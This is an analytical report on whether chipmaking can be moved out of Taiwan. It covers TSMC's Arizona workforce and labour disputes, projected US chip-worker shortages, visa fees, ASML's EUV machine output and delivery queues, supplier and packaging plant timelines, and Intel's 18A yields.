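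TSMC had more than 3,500 employees in Arizona in December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. Plant Services had given the same figure that summer, so the true number may be higher by now. There is no newer breakdown by origin. If TSMC hired all 500 workers added since the last breakdown in the US and nobody went home, the American share would be about 60%. It could be higher if Americans have replaced some of the Taiwanese trainers. A reasonable guess for the American share is between half and two-thirds.

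More than 90% of the technicians TSMC hired in the US are Arizonans, according to Fresh Start Women. That figure excludes technicians on loan from Taiwan, and TSMC did not say how many there were.

TSMC has to add roughly 600–800 employees a year to reach 6,000 by the end of the decade. It added an average of nearly 700 a year between April 2021 and May 2025, including transfers from Taiwan, so the target is realistic. But if the latest headcount is accurate, growth has since slowed to about 300 a year.

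### Disputes over jobs and working hours

In July 2023, TSMC blamed the delay to fab 1 on a shortage of skilled installers, a claim that a construction union called "offensive". TSMC replied that it did not intend to replace American workers with foreigners and would continue to hire locally, according to the Taipei Times. 9to5Mac reported that the company had decided to bring in around 500 Taiwanese workers to speed up construction. Shilov's figure of more than 1,000 probably includes people who stayed to run the fab.

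Both sides had an interest in their version, because the union wanted the work and TSMC had to explain a delay. Both could also have been right, since Arizona may have had plenty of good pipefitters but few who had installed equipment in a leading-edge fab.

Disputes inside the fab were about hours and promotion. Shilov reports that TSMC expected longer hours than usual in the US, and that a lawsuit accused it of favouring Taiwanese employees for promotion. Castanares conceded to Axios that the company was not the right fit for everyone. Demanding working conditions make recruitment harder, but an employer can change them much faster than a country can train engineers.

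### Where the shortage of 67,100 comes from

*Chipping Away* projects that the US chip industry will be short of 67,100 workers by 2030. Oxford Economics reached the number in three steps:

1. It projected that the industry would grow from 345,000 jobs in 2023 to 460,000 in 2030. About 85,000 of the new jobs would be technical. Another 153,000 technical workers would leave and need replacing, for a total of 238,000 openings.
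2. It compared graduates with job openings across the whole US economy. Graduates in relevant fields would fall short of openings by 20% for technicians and 39% for engineers and computer scientists.
3. It applied those percentages to the chip industry's openings. This gave shortages of 26,400 technicians, 27,300 engineers and 13,400 computer scientists.

The study's model implies that 67,100 of the industry's 238,000 technical openings, or 28%, would stay unfilled. Those openings include both new jobs and replacements. The study's headline figure, that 58% of new jobs could go unfilled, assumes that companies fill every replacement job first.

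The second step doesn't account for how attractive the chip industry is. It also matches each job with one graduate, even though, according to the study itself, a technician may start an apprenticeship straight from school. TSMC doesn't require a degree for its technician jobs, so the projected shortage of technicians is weak evidence of whether the company can fill them. Many of the missing computer scientists would design chips rather than make them.

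The number of jobs is uncertain too. Oxford Economics' main projection is growth of 114,800 jobs, but it also modelled growth of 53,900 and of 165,000. In 2023, TSMC expected to employ 4,500 people at two Arizona fabs. It now expects to employ 6,000 at three, and the latest expansion would add over 10,000 more, according to press reports cited by The Korea Times. The total of over 16,000 would equal about 11% of the 140,000 jobs in chip-related occupations that TSMC's website counts in the Phoenix area.

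The Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned the study and used it to ask for training programmes and easier residence for foreign graduates. A large estimated shortage of workers helped its case, but the figure is easy to check because the method is published.

### Could better pay or immigration close the gap?

The size of a worker shortage depends on the wage offered. If chipmakers paid more, some people would move from other industries, and more students would choose relevant courses. Oxford Economics left wages out of its model and held these choices fixed.

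US colleges produce about 132,700 engineering graduates a year in relevant fields, including about 24,100 foreign graduates who then leave the country. In the model, an assumed 38% of the remaining 108,600 take engineering jobs. The chip industry is projected to be short about 3,900 engineers a year. Higher pay would eliminate that shortage if it raised the 38% to just over 41% and the extra engineers all went into chips. The shortage would also disappear if the industry could hire one in six of the foreign graduates who leave.

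TSMC could afford to pay technicians more. World Journal puts their pay at about $30 an hour. Raising that by $10 for 3,000 technicians at three fabs would cost about $62 million a year. The Arizona site made a profit of $514 million in 2025 with only one fab in production, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026).

A shortage of training places may limit the supply of technicians more than pay does. About 900 people have completed the ten-day introductory course at Maricopa's community colleges since 2022, and another 4,000 who passed a preliminary test are waiting for a place, according to World Journal. Many applicants may still drop out or prove unsuitable.

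Raising pay would do less to relieve a shortage of experienced engineers. TSMC could attract some from Intel's Arizona fabs, but this would only move the shortage to Intel, and the engineers would still have to learn TSMC's process. New graduates take years to gain experience, but TSMC is investing in them. It had 16 interns in Arizona in 2023, 130 in 2024 and over 200 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC increases Arizona internships to feed its Phoenix fabs*.

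### Visas for engineers from Taiwan

US visa policy became less predictable in 2025, when President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on certain petitions for H-1B visas, which let foreigners work in specialised jobs. Courts blocked the fee in 2026. In August, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a new fee of $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit. Employers previously paid the government about $2,000–5,000. The rule could become final by the end of 2026, according to Mint's *H-1B visa fee may be hiked soon as per US plans*, but opponents dispute the department's power to charge this fee too.

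Reports disagree about how much the proposed H-1B fee increase would hurt TSMC. World Journal's *H-1B申請費擬漲 鳳凰城台積電台灣社區受衝擊*, citing a local broadcaster, says that most of the Taiwanese employees in Phoenix depend on H-1B visas. An immigration lawyer quoted in World Journal's *H-1B擬加費10萬 台積電外派有解 多透過E-2簽證等赴美* says that they come mainly on E-2 visas, which are open to citizens of countries with a suitable treaty and involve no lottery. Her account is more convincing, because a company that rotates staff on a schedule can hardly rely on a lottery. But TSMC does file some H-1B applications, and some of its suppliers don't qualify for E-2 and may have to use the L-1, a visa for transfers within a company.

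Visas can be a problem even without the fee. UDN reported in May 2026 that TSMC had told Yeh Chun-hsien, a Taiwanese minister who sits on its board, that it had trouble with applications and approvals.

The government is also considering a $100,000 fee for Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign students work in the US for up to three years after graduating, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision*. More than half of the engineers who earn master's degrees in the US are foreign citizens, so this fee could do more harm in the long run. It would discourage employers from hiring many of the people *Chipping Away* recommends keeping.

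### Is labour the main thing holding Arizona back?

If a lack of workers set the pace in Arizona, there should be late starts, idle machines, poor yields, unfilled jobs or sharply rising pay. The record is mixed:

| Possible sign | What has happened | Does it point to labour? |
|---|---|---|
| Late start | TSMC delayed fab 1 in 2023 and blamed a lack of installers | Yes, for that stage |
| Building or machines standing idle | Fab 2's building was complete months before its machines arrived | Unclear, as fitting out or orders could explain it |
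| Poor yields | TSMC says yields have matched Taiwan's | No |
| Unfilled jobs | 167 different openings in September 2026 | Unclear |
| Rising pay | Technicians earn more than the state average, but there is no published trend | Unknown |

The strongest evidence against a general shortage is how well fab 1 has run. Castanares told AZ Big Media that quality and yield matched the mother fab "from the very first lot", which she credited to Taiwanese experts working with adaptable local staff. TSMC also told Yeh that the trial run had gone surprisingly smoothly. Both accounts come from the company, but TSMC gave the second while also complaining about labour shortages, so it wasn't reporting only good news.

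The 167 openings at TSMC's Phoenix plant listed in World Journal's *台積電鳳凰城廠 167職缺徵才 涵蓋工程、資訊科技等項目* don't look alarming. *Chipping Away* puts annual replacement rates at 11% for technicians and 6% for engineers, so a workforce of 3,500 would lose around 300 people a year. At that rate, 167 openings would be about seven months of ordinary turnover, although one opening may cover several jobs. Some openings require no experience.

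A shortage of workers therefore probably delayed the installation of fab 1's machines, but there is little sign that it has limited production since. Fab 2's tighter schedule will be a further test of whether there are enough workers. Its staff will still need some help from Taiwan because N3 uses slightly different machines.

The problem would be much greater if TSMC had to replace its Taiwanese fabs quickly. About 87% of its 83,000 employees, or roughly 72,000 people, work in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis. Fab 1 drew about 1,100 staff from Taiwan. Ten such fabs starting together would need 11,000, or 15% of the Taiwanese workforce, including many of its most experienced people. TSMC already moves hundreds of engineers between its Taiwanese sites to support new processes, its chief financial officer said in HK01's *台積電重申最先進製程留台灣 專家：特朗普任內4成產能赴美難企*.

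Many of those engineers might also refuse to go. Chang Kuo-chi, a professor at National Taiwan University, said in AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Needs Reassurances on Semiconductor Reshoring* that some would see a move to the US as a step down and would want generous pay to accept it. TSMC would need far fewer people from Taiwan if it opened the fabs in stages and sent the same teams from one to the next. But if each team stayed a year or two, the last fabs would open several years after the first.

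## How fast could the machines be supplied?

Even a fully staffed fab has to wait for its machines. If ASML sent half of its EUV output to new fabs outside Taiwan, those fabs would have as many EUV machines as Taiwan has now in three to three and a half years. If they got only the share that Taiwan buys today, it would take about five years. Installing the last machines and starting production on them would add roughly another year.

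### Why EUV machines set the pace

A chipmaker facing a long wait for a deposition or etching machine can try another vendor, although it would have to requalify that process step. Only ASML makes EUV machines, so chipmakers have to wait for those.

An EUV machine fires a laser at tiny drops of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, turning the tin into a hot plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Very few companies can make the main parts. Trumpf, a German firm, supplies the laser, and ASML makes the rest of the light source.

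The mirrors come from another German firm, Carl Zeiss SMT. ASML would be "materially unable to conduct its business" if Zeiss could not maintain or expand production, according to ASML's annual report, as quoted by the blog longform.social. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report*, but only Zeiss supplies these optics. Each machine model also needs its own version of them. In July 2026, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts that the company would stop building one older EUV model around the end of the year because it would run out of Zeiss optics for it, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

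Other machines may be in short supply too. Fabs still use older lithography machines for most layers, including immersion machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer. ASML expected to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, roughly as many as in 2025, and planned 30% more for 2027. In October, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said, without limiting his remark to EUV machines, that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

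Inspection machines are also selling fast because newer nodes need more checks, but fast sales alone don't prove a shortage. It is less clear whether deposition and etching machines are in short supply. The same building boom must be raising demand for them, but their makers don't all depend on a single mirror supplier.

### How many EUV machines ASML makes

ASML makes two kinds of EUV machine. Low-NA machines, the standard kind, do nearly all of today's EUV work. High-NA machines collect light over a wider angle and print finer detail, but they cost up to $400 million each and few fabs use them yet. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *Financial performance*, part of ASML's annual report, and later figures come from its July 2026 statements.

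| Year | Low-NA machines | High-NA machines | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | 2 | Sales recorded |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 | Sales recorded |
| 2026 | About 65 | Not given | Expected shipments |
| 2027 | About 85 | Not given | Planned capacity |
| 2028 | About 110 | Not given | Capacity under study |

The 2026 target of 65 EUV machines looks realistic. Shilov (2026) writes in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* that ASML sold 17 in the third quarter, about 26% of the target.

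ASML's plans grew quickly during 2026. In January, ASML said it had "plenty of time" to deal with 2027 demand, according to Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*. In April, it planned at least 60 low-NA machines for 2026 and at least 80 for 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In July, it raised those figures and added the possible increase for 2028 (ASML, 2026). By October, even the larger plan was too small.

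### How long it takes ASML to expand

The jump from 44 low-NA machines to about 65 in one year shows that ASML can expand quickly when it has spare floor space. Fouquet said in July that the company could reach 110 a year by using its existing cleanrooms better. Zeiss and the other key suppliers would have to keep pace, and he credited them with part of the recent increase. ASML was already preparing for 2028, about 18 months ahead, although it did not yet have orders for all 110 machines.

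Growth beyond that may need new buildings. ASML started work on a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026. It still has to build the cleanrooms there, equip them and train staff, so the campus probably won't add many machines before 2029 or 2030. An order placed today could increase supply somewhat within 18 months to two years, but a large further increase would take three years or more.

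### How many machines are in Taiwan?

The best public figures cover TSMC's fabs worldwide rather than Taiwan alone. AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* (2024) reported that TSMC had 56% of the world's installed EUV machines, up from 42% in 2019. Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools* says TSMC had 130 machines in mid-2024 and now "likely" has around 200.

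TSMC probably did not yet have 200 EUV machines at the time of the estimate. The article covers six years of EUV production that began in 2019, so it seems to describe 2025. ASML sold only about 70 EUV machines between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, and TSMC would have had to buy all of them to go from 130 to 200.

A total of 200 EUV machines is more believable for the end of 2026. ASML will have sold about 135 between mid-2024 and then. If TSMC kept buying 56% of them, it would have about 206 in all. Its share has probably fallen, because memory makers now buy many more EUV machines, and TrendForce (2026) suggested that the 56% figure is becoming outdated. If TSMC bought 40% of the machines sold since mid-2024, it would have about 184.

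Some of these machines are in Arizona. If 10–20 are there, which is a guess, about 165–195 are in Taiwan. The calculations below use 180.

New fabs would need fewer than 180 machines, because newer machines are faster. ASML's current main model can print 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor. If half of Taiwan's machines run at each speed, the average is 195, and about 150 new machines could match the output of the 180. The actual number depends on how many older machines TSMC has upgraded.

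### The replacement calculation

The time ASML would need is

years = machines needed ÷ (machines made per year × share sent to the new fabs)

If ASML kept making 65 machines a year, its 2026 rate, and half went to the new fabs, supplying 150 machines would take 150 ÷ (65 × 0.5), or 4.6 years. The wait will be shorter if ASML increases production as planned. The table starts in January 2027 and assumes ASML makes 85 machines that year and 110 in each later year.

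| Share of output sent to the new fabs | Years to supply 150 machines | Years to supply 180 machines |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Half | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 32% | 4.5 | 5.3 |

Shilov reports that Taiwan accounted for 32% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers all types of machine and only one quarter, so Taiwan's share of EUV machines could be rather different. At a 32% share, if chipmakers in Taiwan sent all their new machines abroad instead of installing them on the island, no other customer would have to give up any, but supplying the machines would still take about five years.

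If ASML never makes more than 85 machines a year, supplying 150 would take 3.5 years with half of its output and 5.5 years with 32%.

These times run only until ASML ships the last machine. TSMC expects its second Arizona fab to reach volume production nine to twelve months after the first machines arrive, so a year is a reasonable allowance for the last group. To have all 150 machines running within three years, the minimum that BCG gave, ASML would have to ship them in the first two years, which would take 77% of its planned output for 2027 and 2028.

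Assuming that half of ASML's output could go to new logic fabs is already ambitious, because it would hurt the makers of memory chips. They accounted for 49% of ASML's machine sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to Benzinga. AI processors need memory too, so taking EUV machines away from memory makers to build logic fabs faster could move the shortage from logic chips to memory.

All of these results also assume that the fabs are ready to receive the machines. A company with priority for delivery could still have to wait until its cleanroom is finished. Futurum Group reported that ASML expected to ship more machines in the second half of 2026 partly because customers' cleanrooms would not be ready earlier.

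### What could shorten the wait

Faster machines help almost as much as extra ones. Dassen estimated that 30% more EUV machines in 2027 would increase wafer capacity by about 45%, because ASML will have stopped selling its slowest current model. The next version should print 260 wafers an hour, fast enough that about 135 machines could replace Taiwan's 180.

Larger gains will come too late for a project that starts now. ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source that should allow its machines to process about 330 wafers an hour by 2031. It is also working with TSMC on larger photomasks that could raise the output of high-NA machines by 40%, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). But ASML expects a pilot line for the masks by 2031 and readiness for production by 2033.

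Chipmakers can also get more output from the machines they already have. ASML sells upgrades for installed machines, and Dassen said in a company interview that many of these are mainly software and take little machine time. If TSMC's 130 machines were 56% of the total in mid-2024, the world had about 230 then and will have about 365 at the end of 2026. Around 185 of those would be outside Taiwan. Raising those machines' output by 10% would add as much capacity as 18 or 19 machines, without any new cleanroom. But many of those machines make memory chips, so only part of the gain would go to logic chips.

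With practice, TSMC learned to process more wafers with each EUV machine. According to Tom's Hardware, it produced 30 times as many wafers with EUV after six years as it did at the start, with about ten times as many machines, so each machine handled about three times as many wafers. Some of the gain came from newer models and probably some from machines that had little work in 2019, but TSMC also improved its maintenance and made its own pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off the photomask.

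A less experienced company would get fewer wafers from the same machine. If a newcomer managed two-thirds of TSMC's output per machine, it would need 225 machines instead of 150. At half of ASML's planned output, supplying them would take 4.3 years instead of three.

Fabs could also use immersion machines for some layers that they now print with EUV, but they would have to print each of these layers in several passes, a method called multi-patterning. This takes more machine time, adds steps that can go wrong and requires engineers to qualify the process again. Memory makers are instead replacing multi-patterning with single EUV exposures to save money. Immersion machines are not plentiful either, so this would help most with a few layers on older nodes.

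### What the AI boom does to the queue

Demand for AI chips has made the queue much longer. At the end of 2025, ASML had €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, compared with total sales of €32.7 billion that year. If nearly all of those orders were for machines, they equalled about 19 months of machine sales at the 2025 rate. That is close to how far ahead chipmakers usually reserve scarce machines, which is 18–24 months.

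The queue has grown since then. By July 2026, ASML had nearly enough EUV orders to fill 2027, and many for 2028. *ASML will be unable to meet AI-driven customer demand in 2027, 2028* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) reported that by October some customers wanted to order for 2029 and even 2030. A chipmaker that joins the queue now will probably not get its first EUV machine until 2028 or 2029.

Established customers are better placed than newcomers to get machines quickly. TSMC could redirect a machine ordered for Taiwan to Arizona, as long as the building there is ready. Intel and Samsung could move machines between their own projects. A new company, or a government wanting its own fab, would have to persuade ASML or one of these customers to give up a place in the queue. If ASML honoured every order for 2027 and set aside half of its output from January 2028, it would deliver the 150th machine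 in autumn 2030, about nine months later than if it had started in January 2027.

Some of the demand may be temporary. Customers who fear a shortage have a reason to ask for more machines than they need, and ASML benefits when investors believe demand is strong. But its customers are signing long-term agreements with their own buyers, which makes a wave of cancellations less likely.

The AI boom also pays for the expansion that a rebuilding effort would rely on. ASML would have had little reason to prepare to make 110 machines a year if customers still wanted fewer than 50. If spending on AI fell after ASML had expanded, new fabs could get machines much sooner, but chipmakers would have less reason to build those fabs.

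## When would suppliers and packaging plants follow the fabs?

A few small suppliers have already followed TSMC to Arizona, but most large chemical plants will probably not open there until the early 2030s, when there are enough fabs to buy their output. Packaging plants should open sooner. Companies could make an AI processor's logic chips and package them in the US in 2028 or 2029, using memory and other parts from Asia.

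### What nearby suppliers provide

Chemical firms supply a fab with large amounts of very pure acid, solvent and gas. Cleaning firms strip deposits off used machine parts so the fab can reuse them, and repair shops and machine makers keep spares and technicians nearby because parts wear out. Testing and packaging companies take the finished wafers. In Taiwan, packaging and testing employed about 133,000 people in 2021, compared with 109,000 in wafer fabrication (Hsu 2022, *Taiwan as a Partner in the U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain*).

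Distance from suppliers adds freight costs and forces a fab to hold more stock, such as extra acid in case a ship is late. A fab can't stock every part that might break, so distance can also leave a broken machine idle for longer while a replacement part is shipped.

Developing new materials at a distance is slower still. JSR, a Japanese photoresist maker, used to send samples to TSMC from Japan, the US and Belgium. According to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production*, round-trip shipping alone took weeks in each development cycle, and each new node needs hundreds of test cycles. Many can run at the same time, but if ten had to run in sequence, with two weeks of shipping each, JSR would lose nearly five months. At TSMC's request, JSR formed a joint venture in April 2026 to make photoresist in Taiwan, possibly from 2028.

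This kind of delay matters less in Arizona, where TSMC copies processes whose materials it has already chosen and tested. It would matter a great deal if TSMC wanted to develop new nodes there. JSR's decision also means some of the most advanced suppliers are still moving closer to TSMC's researchers in Taiwan while the fabs spread abroad.

### Why suppliers might wait for six fabs

Kuo, Taiwan's former economy minister, expected suppliers to follow TSMC only after it had completed six US fabs. His April 2025 estimate of seven to eight years would put that between April 2032 and April 2033. Before becoming minister, Kuo had chaired Topco Scientific, a Taiwanese distributor of chip materials. Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed early talks with chemical suppliers but called their moves "not imminent", according to TVBS News.

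His argument is about scale. A supplier has to pay for its plant whether it serves one fab or six, so building makes sense only if

number of fabs × yearly margin per fab ≥ cost of the plant × capital charge

The margin is what the supplier earns from each fab after running costs. The capital charge is the percentage of the plant's cost that the supplier must recover each year, including a return for its investors.

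Suppose a plant costs $200 million and the capital charge is 15%. The supplier then needs $30 million a year. If each fab brings in $5 million, it needs six fabs. Kuo did not publish a calculation, so these numbers only illustrate how he could have arrived at six. The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Illustration | Yearly cost of the plant | Margin per fab | Fabs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
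| $200 million plant | $30 million | $5 million | 6 |
| Same plant, customers pay more | $30 million | $10 million | 3 |
| Same plant, capital charge of 10% | $20 million | $5 million | 4 |
| $300 million plant | $45 million | $5 million | 9 |
| $8 million workshop | $1.2 million | $1.2 million or more | 1 |

The last two plant costs come from real companies. Chang Chun, a Taiwanese chemical group, planned to spend $300 million in Arizona, and Cica-Huntek, which supplies systems for fab buildings, spent about $8 million. This difference in cost helps explain why small service firms can arrive with the first fab while chemical companies wait to build plants.

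A supplier that already ships to Arizona has even less reason to build a plant there. It keeps most of its sales without one, so it should count only the extra profit from lower freight costs and new orders. But Kuo counted only TSMC's fabs, and suppliers in Arizona can also sell to Intel.

### Would ten fabs bring the date forward?

TSMC's latest plan would give Arizona nine or ten fabs, but suppliers would still have to wait for the sixth. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026), citing TrendForce, gave 2030 as the target for production at fabs 3 to 6. That now looks optimistic because TSMC didn't break ground on fab 5 until December 2026. If it starts fab 6 a year later and takes as long as it did with fab 1, the sixth fab will reach volume production in mid-2031. Kuo's date would then be a year or two too late.

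The larger plan could still persuade some suppliers to build early. In the illustration, a supplier that opened when five fabs were running would fall $5 million a year short of covering its costs. Six fabs would only just cover them, so if TSMC stopped there, the supplier would never make up the early loss. With ten fabs, it would earn $20 million a year more than it needed. But a cautious supplier wouldn't count on the extra fabs without a firm schedule for them.

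Ten fabs would also support only one such plant. If two rival suppliers served five fabs each, neither would have enough to support a plant, so a chipmaker that wanted a second source would probably have to keep importing.

Varas and colleagues estimated that it would take two to three years to build new capacity for C4F6, a gas that fabs use for etching. Similar plants would open in 2033 or 2034 if suppliers waited for the sixth fab before starting, but they could open in 2030 or 2031 if suppliers built while TSMC was finishing its fifth and sixth fabs. Peter Hanbury, a consultant at Bain, supports the faster timetable. He said that chemical plants take less time to build than fabs, so suppliers can start later and still be ready (Cheng and Li, 2024, *TSMC, Intel suppliers delay U.S. plants on surging costs, labor crunch*).

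Having most suppliers nearby may not protect a fab from shortages. If its etching process depends on C4F6, for example, the fab still needs that gas even if every other chemical is made nearby.

### What suppliers have done in Arizona

The first wave of suppliers moved too early. Five of them bought land in Casa Grande, a town about half an hour from Intel's fabs and just over an hour from TSMC's. By March 2024, Cheng and Li found, all five had delayed their projects or made them smaller:

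| Supplier | Project | Position in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| LCY Chemical | Chemical plant | Slowed, with chemicals coming by sea at first |
| Solvay | Chemical plant | On hold |
| Chang Chun | Chemical plant | Partly under construction, but much smaller than planned |
| KPCT | Sulphuric acid plant | Postponed |
| Topco Scientific | Logistics centre | On hold |

That August, TrendForce cited a Financial Times report that Chang Chun had postponed its $300 million investment by two years. These were delays rather than cancellations, though some had no new date.

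Executives cited both high building costs and weak local demand. Three of them said that building in Arizona cost four or five times as much as in Asia. If the $200 million in the illustration were the Asian price, the same plant would cost $800 million to $1 billion in Arizona and need 24–30 fabs as customers. No supplier would build on those terms unless customers paid much higher prices. A Topco executive said that local demand did not yet require so many local supplies, and that the company would have had to build its own roads and connect its own water and electricity.

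Conditions have improved since then, because TSMC's first fab is running and its second is close to running. *TSMC's Arizona capex draws Taiwanese capital* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that TSMC's expansion was speeding up suppliers' moves to the US. Cica-Huntek opened its Phoenix facility that month (Chen, *Cica-Huntek opens Arizona plant to support advanced chip manufacturing in the US*, 2026). Gudeng, which makes products for handling wafers and packages, started operating in Arizona in October (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC supplier Gudeng launches operations at Arizona plant*, 2026). These openings are a better sign than land purchases, but neither company makes the bulk chemicals that the 2024 projects were meant to supply.

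Official totals make the cluster look larger than it is. The Arizona Commerce Authority counts more than 70 semiconductor expansions since 2020, worth over $314 billion. If that includes TSMC's whole $265 billion plan, only about $49 billion is left for everyone else. Data Center Dynamics puts Intel's two new fabs at about $30 billion, which would leave roughly $19 billion for suppliers and packaging companies.

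Governments may help lower the cost of moving. The US–Taiwan trade deal of January 2026 provides for $250 billion of additional Taiwanese investment to bring other parts of the supply chain to the US, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. If this gave suppliers cheaper finance, they could justify building with fewer fabs to serve, as in the 10% row of the first table. But Yeh Chun-hsien, the Taiwanese minister on TSMC's board, said in May that the rules would have to change before chemical and equipment suppliers could invest, according to Focus Taiwan.

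### Why Arizona's wafers still go to Taiwan

TSMC's first Arizona chips for Apple, Nvidia and AMD went to Taiwan for packaging, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nd Arizona Fab Reportedly to Install 3nm Gear in 3Q26* (2025). Many Arizona chips still went there in April 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by 聯合新聞網 as *台積電高層：擬2029年前在亞利桑那州啟用晶片封裝廠*.

Wafers are light and valuable enough to send to Taiwan by air, so shipping them is not very slow. The larger problems are tariffs and capacity. Chips that return to the US after packaging face a tariff of at least 15%, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* that packaging has at times limited Nvidia's shipments of AI processors more than wafer supply has.

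CoWoS packaging has two main stages. Engineers first attach the logic chips and memory to a silicon layer that contains very fine wiring. They then mount the assembly on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects it to the rest of the computer. A US packaging plant must be able to do both stages, or another company nearby must do one of them.

TSMC plans two packaging plants in Arizona. The American packaging company Amkor is building a campus there, and SPIL, part of Taiwan's ASE group, has also announced a plant.

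| Plant | Status | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Amkor, phase 1 | Building due for completion by mid-2027 | Production in early 2028 |
| TSMC, first plant | Early construction since 2026 | CoWoS and chip stacking before 2029 |
| Amkor, phase 2 | Construction due to start in late 2027 | Completion by the end of 2029 |
| TSMC, second plant | Planned | None |
| SPIL | Announced | None |

TSMC has brought its own packaging plans forward. In mid-2025, the Taiwanese press expected TSMC's first Arizona packaging plant to concentrate on stacking chips, which would have left CoWoS in Taiwan. The company was still looking for land. That December, TrendForce reported that TSMC could no longer wait for a site outside its existing campus and would probably reuse land inside it. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, said in April 2026 that the company aimed to have both CoWoS and chip stacking in Arizona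 before 2029.

Zhang's target leaves about two and a half years from the start of construction. That should be possible if the building takes two years, as Amkor expects for its second phase, but only about six months would remain to install machines and test the process. Zhang promised packaging capability but did not mention volume. TSMC had still not said in December which products the plant would package or when, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

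Amkor may be ready first, though not necessarily to package AI processors. The Taiwanese press expects it to handle a packaging method that Apple uses and the second stage of CoWoS. Its October 2024 memorandum with TSMC included CoWoS, according to The Tribune's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in US*. In June 2026, TSMC and Amkor announced a ten-year agreement under which TSMC will buy packaging and testing from Amkor in Arizona. They did not say how much TSMC will buy or which methods Amkor will use first.

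Customers are helping to pay for the packaging expansion, which solves part of the problem that stopped the chemical suppliers. Nvidia agreed in July to pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance. In September, Amkor said customers had committed to more than its first phase could supply, and it raised its planned investment to $12 billion. The first phase will have 33,000 square metres of cleanroom and the second will add 60,000, so only about a third of the planned space will be available in 2028.

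TSMC is also building a large packaging base in Chiayi, Taiwan, where one plant was due to start production in 2026 and another in 2027. Even if the Arizona projects stay on schedule, Taiwan will probably still package most of TSMC's AI processors at the end of the decade.

### From wafer to finished processor in the US

Packaging plants in Arizona will still need substrates and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Japanese and Taiwanese companies make most of the large substrates for AI processors. Kuo conceded in 2025 that Taiwan's circuit-board makers might have to adjust their operations if trade barriers lasted, but he did not suggest they would move to Arizona.

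South Korea makes most of the world's HBM. SK Hynix announced in 2024 that it would build a plant in Indiana to stack and package memory chips, with production planned for 2028. The chips could still come from South Korea. Micron, which is building memory fabs in Idaho, is a more likely source of HBM made entirely in the US.

The date of the first "American" AI processor depends on how much of it has to be made in the US. TSMC's Arizona fab already makes the logic chips for Nvidia's Blackwell. If Amkor starts with CoWoS, it could package the first of them in the US in early 2028. If the industry has to wait for TSMC's own packaging plant, packaging is more likely to start in late 2028, with substantial volumes in 2029.

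A processor whose memory and substrate also come from US factories is unlikely before the early 2030s. Even that processor would probably contain imported chemicals and materials, and its makers would still depend on EUV machines from the Netherlands.

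## How fast have other chipmakers and countries caught up?

Experienced chipmakers have taken four to six years to bring a new leading-edge process or a new US fab to volume production. Intel will probably need about eight years to make such chips in volume for outside customers. Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer, expects its first small volumes after more than five years. China has worked towards self-sufficiency for over a decade and still makes its best chips without EUV machines. Several of these projects have missed their promised dates by years, which is a reason to be wary of short forecasts.

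### Intel's attempt to regain the lead

Intel led the world in process technology for decades but lost the lead in the late 2010s, when its 10-nanometre process arrived about three years late and TSMC began making comparable chips in 2018. In July 2021, Intel published a plan to introduce five processes in four years, ending with 18A, a rival to TSMC's N2. It already had fabs, thousands of experienced engineers and a development site in Oregon. In August 2025, the US government took a stake of about 10% in the company, paying mostly with grants it had already promised.

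Intel began volume production on 18A in the second half of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*. That was about a year after Intel had said the process would be ready, but close to when TSMC started N2 in Taiwan. A company outside Taiwan can therefore launch a new node at about the same time as TSMC.

Good yields took longer. An Intel executive said in 2025 that yields were improving only erratically when Lip-Bu Tan became chief executive that March (HotHardware, *Intel Teases Panther Lake Launch As 18A Chip Yield Update Shows Strength*). They then began to improve by about 7% a month. In early 2026, Intel's finance chief said some wafers still had far more working chips than others. Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (2026) adds that Intel expected to reach the industry's usual yields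 only in 2027.

Tan has put the yield at 70%, without saying which chips he meant or what he counted as working. BlueFin, an investment research firm, estimated that 18A probably had a defect density near 0.1 per square centimetre, according to TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process is finally running smoothly* (2026). In the simple yield model, that density gives a 90% yield for a chip of one square centimetre, whereas a 70% yield implies a density of 0.36. Both estimates could be right if Tan was describing much larger chips or counting only those fast enough to sell.

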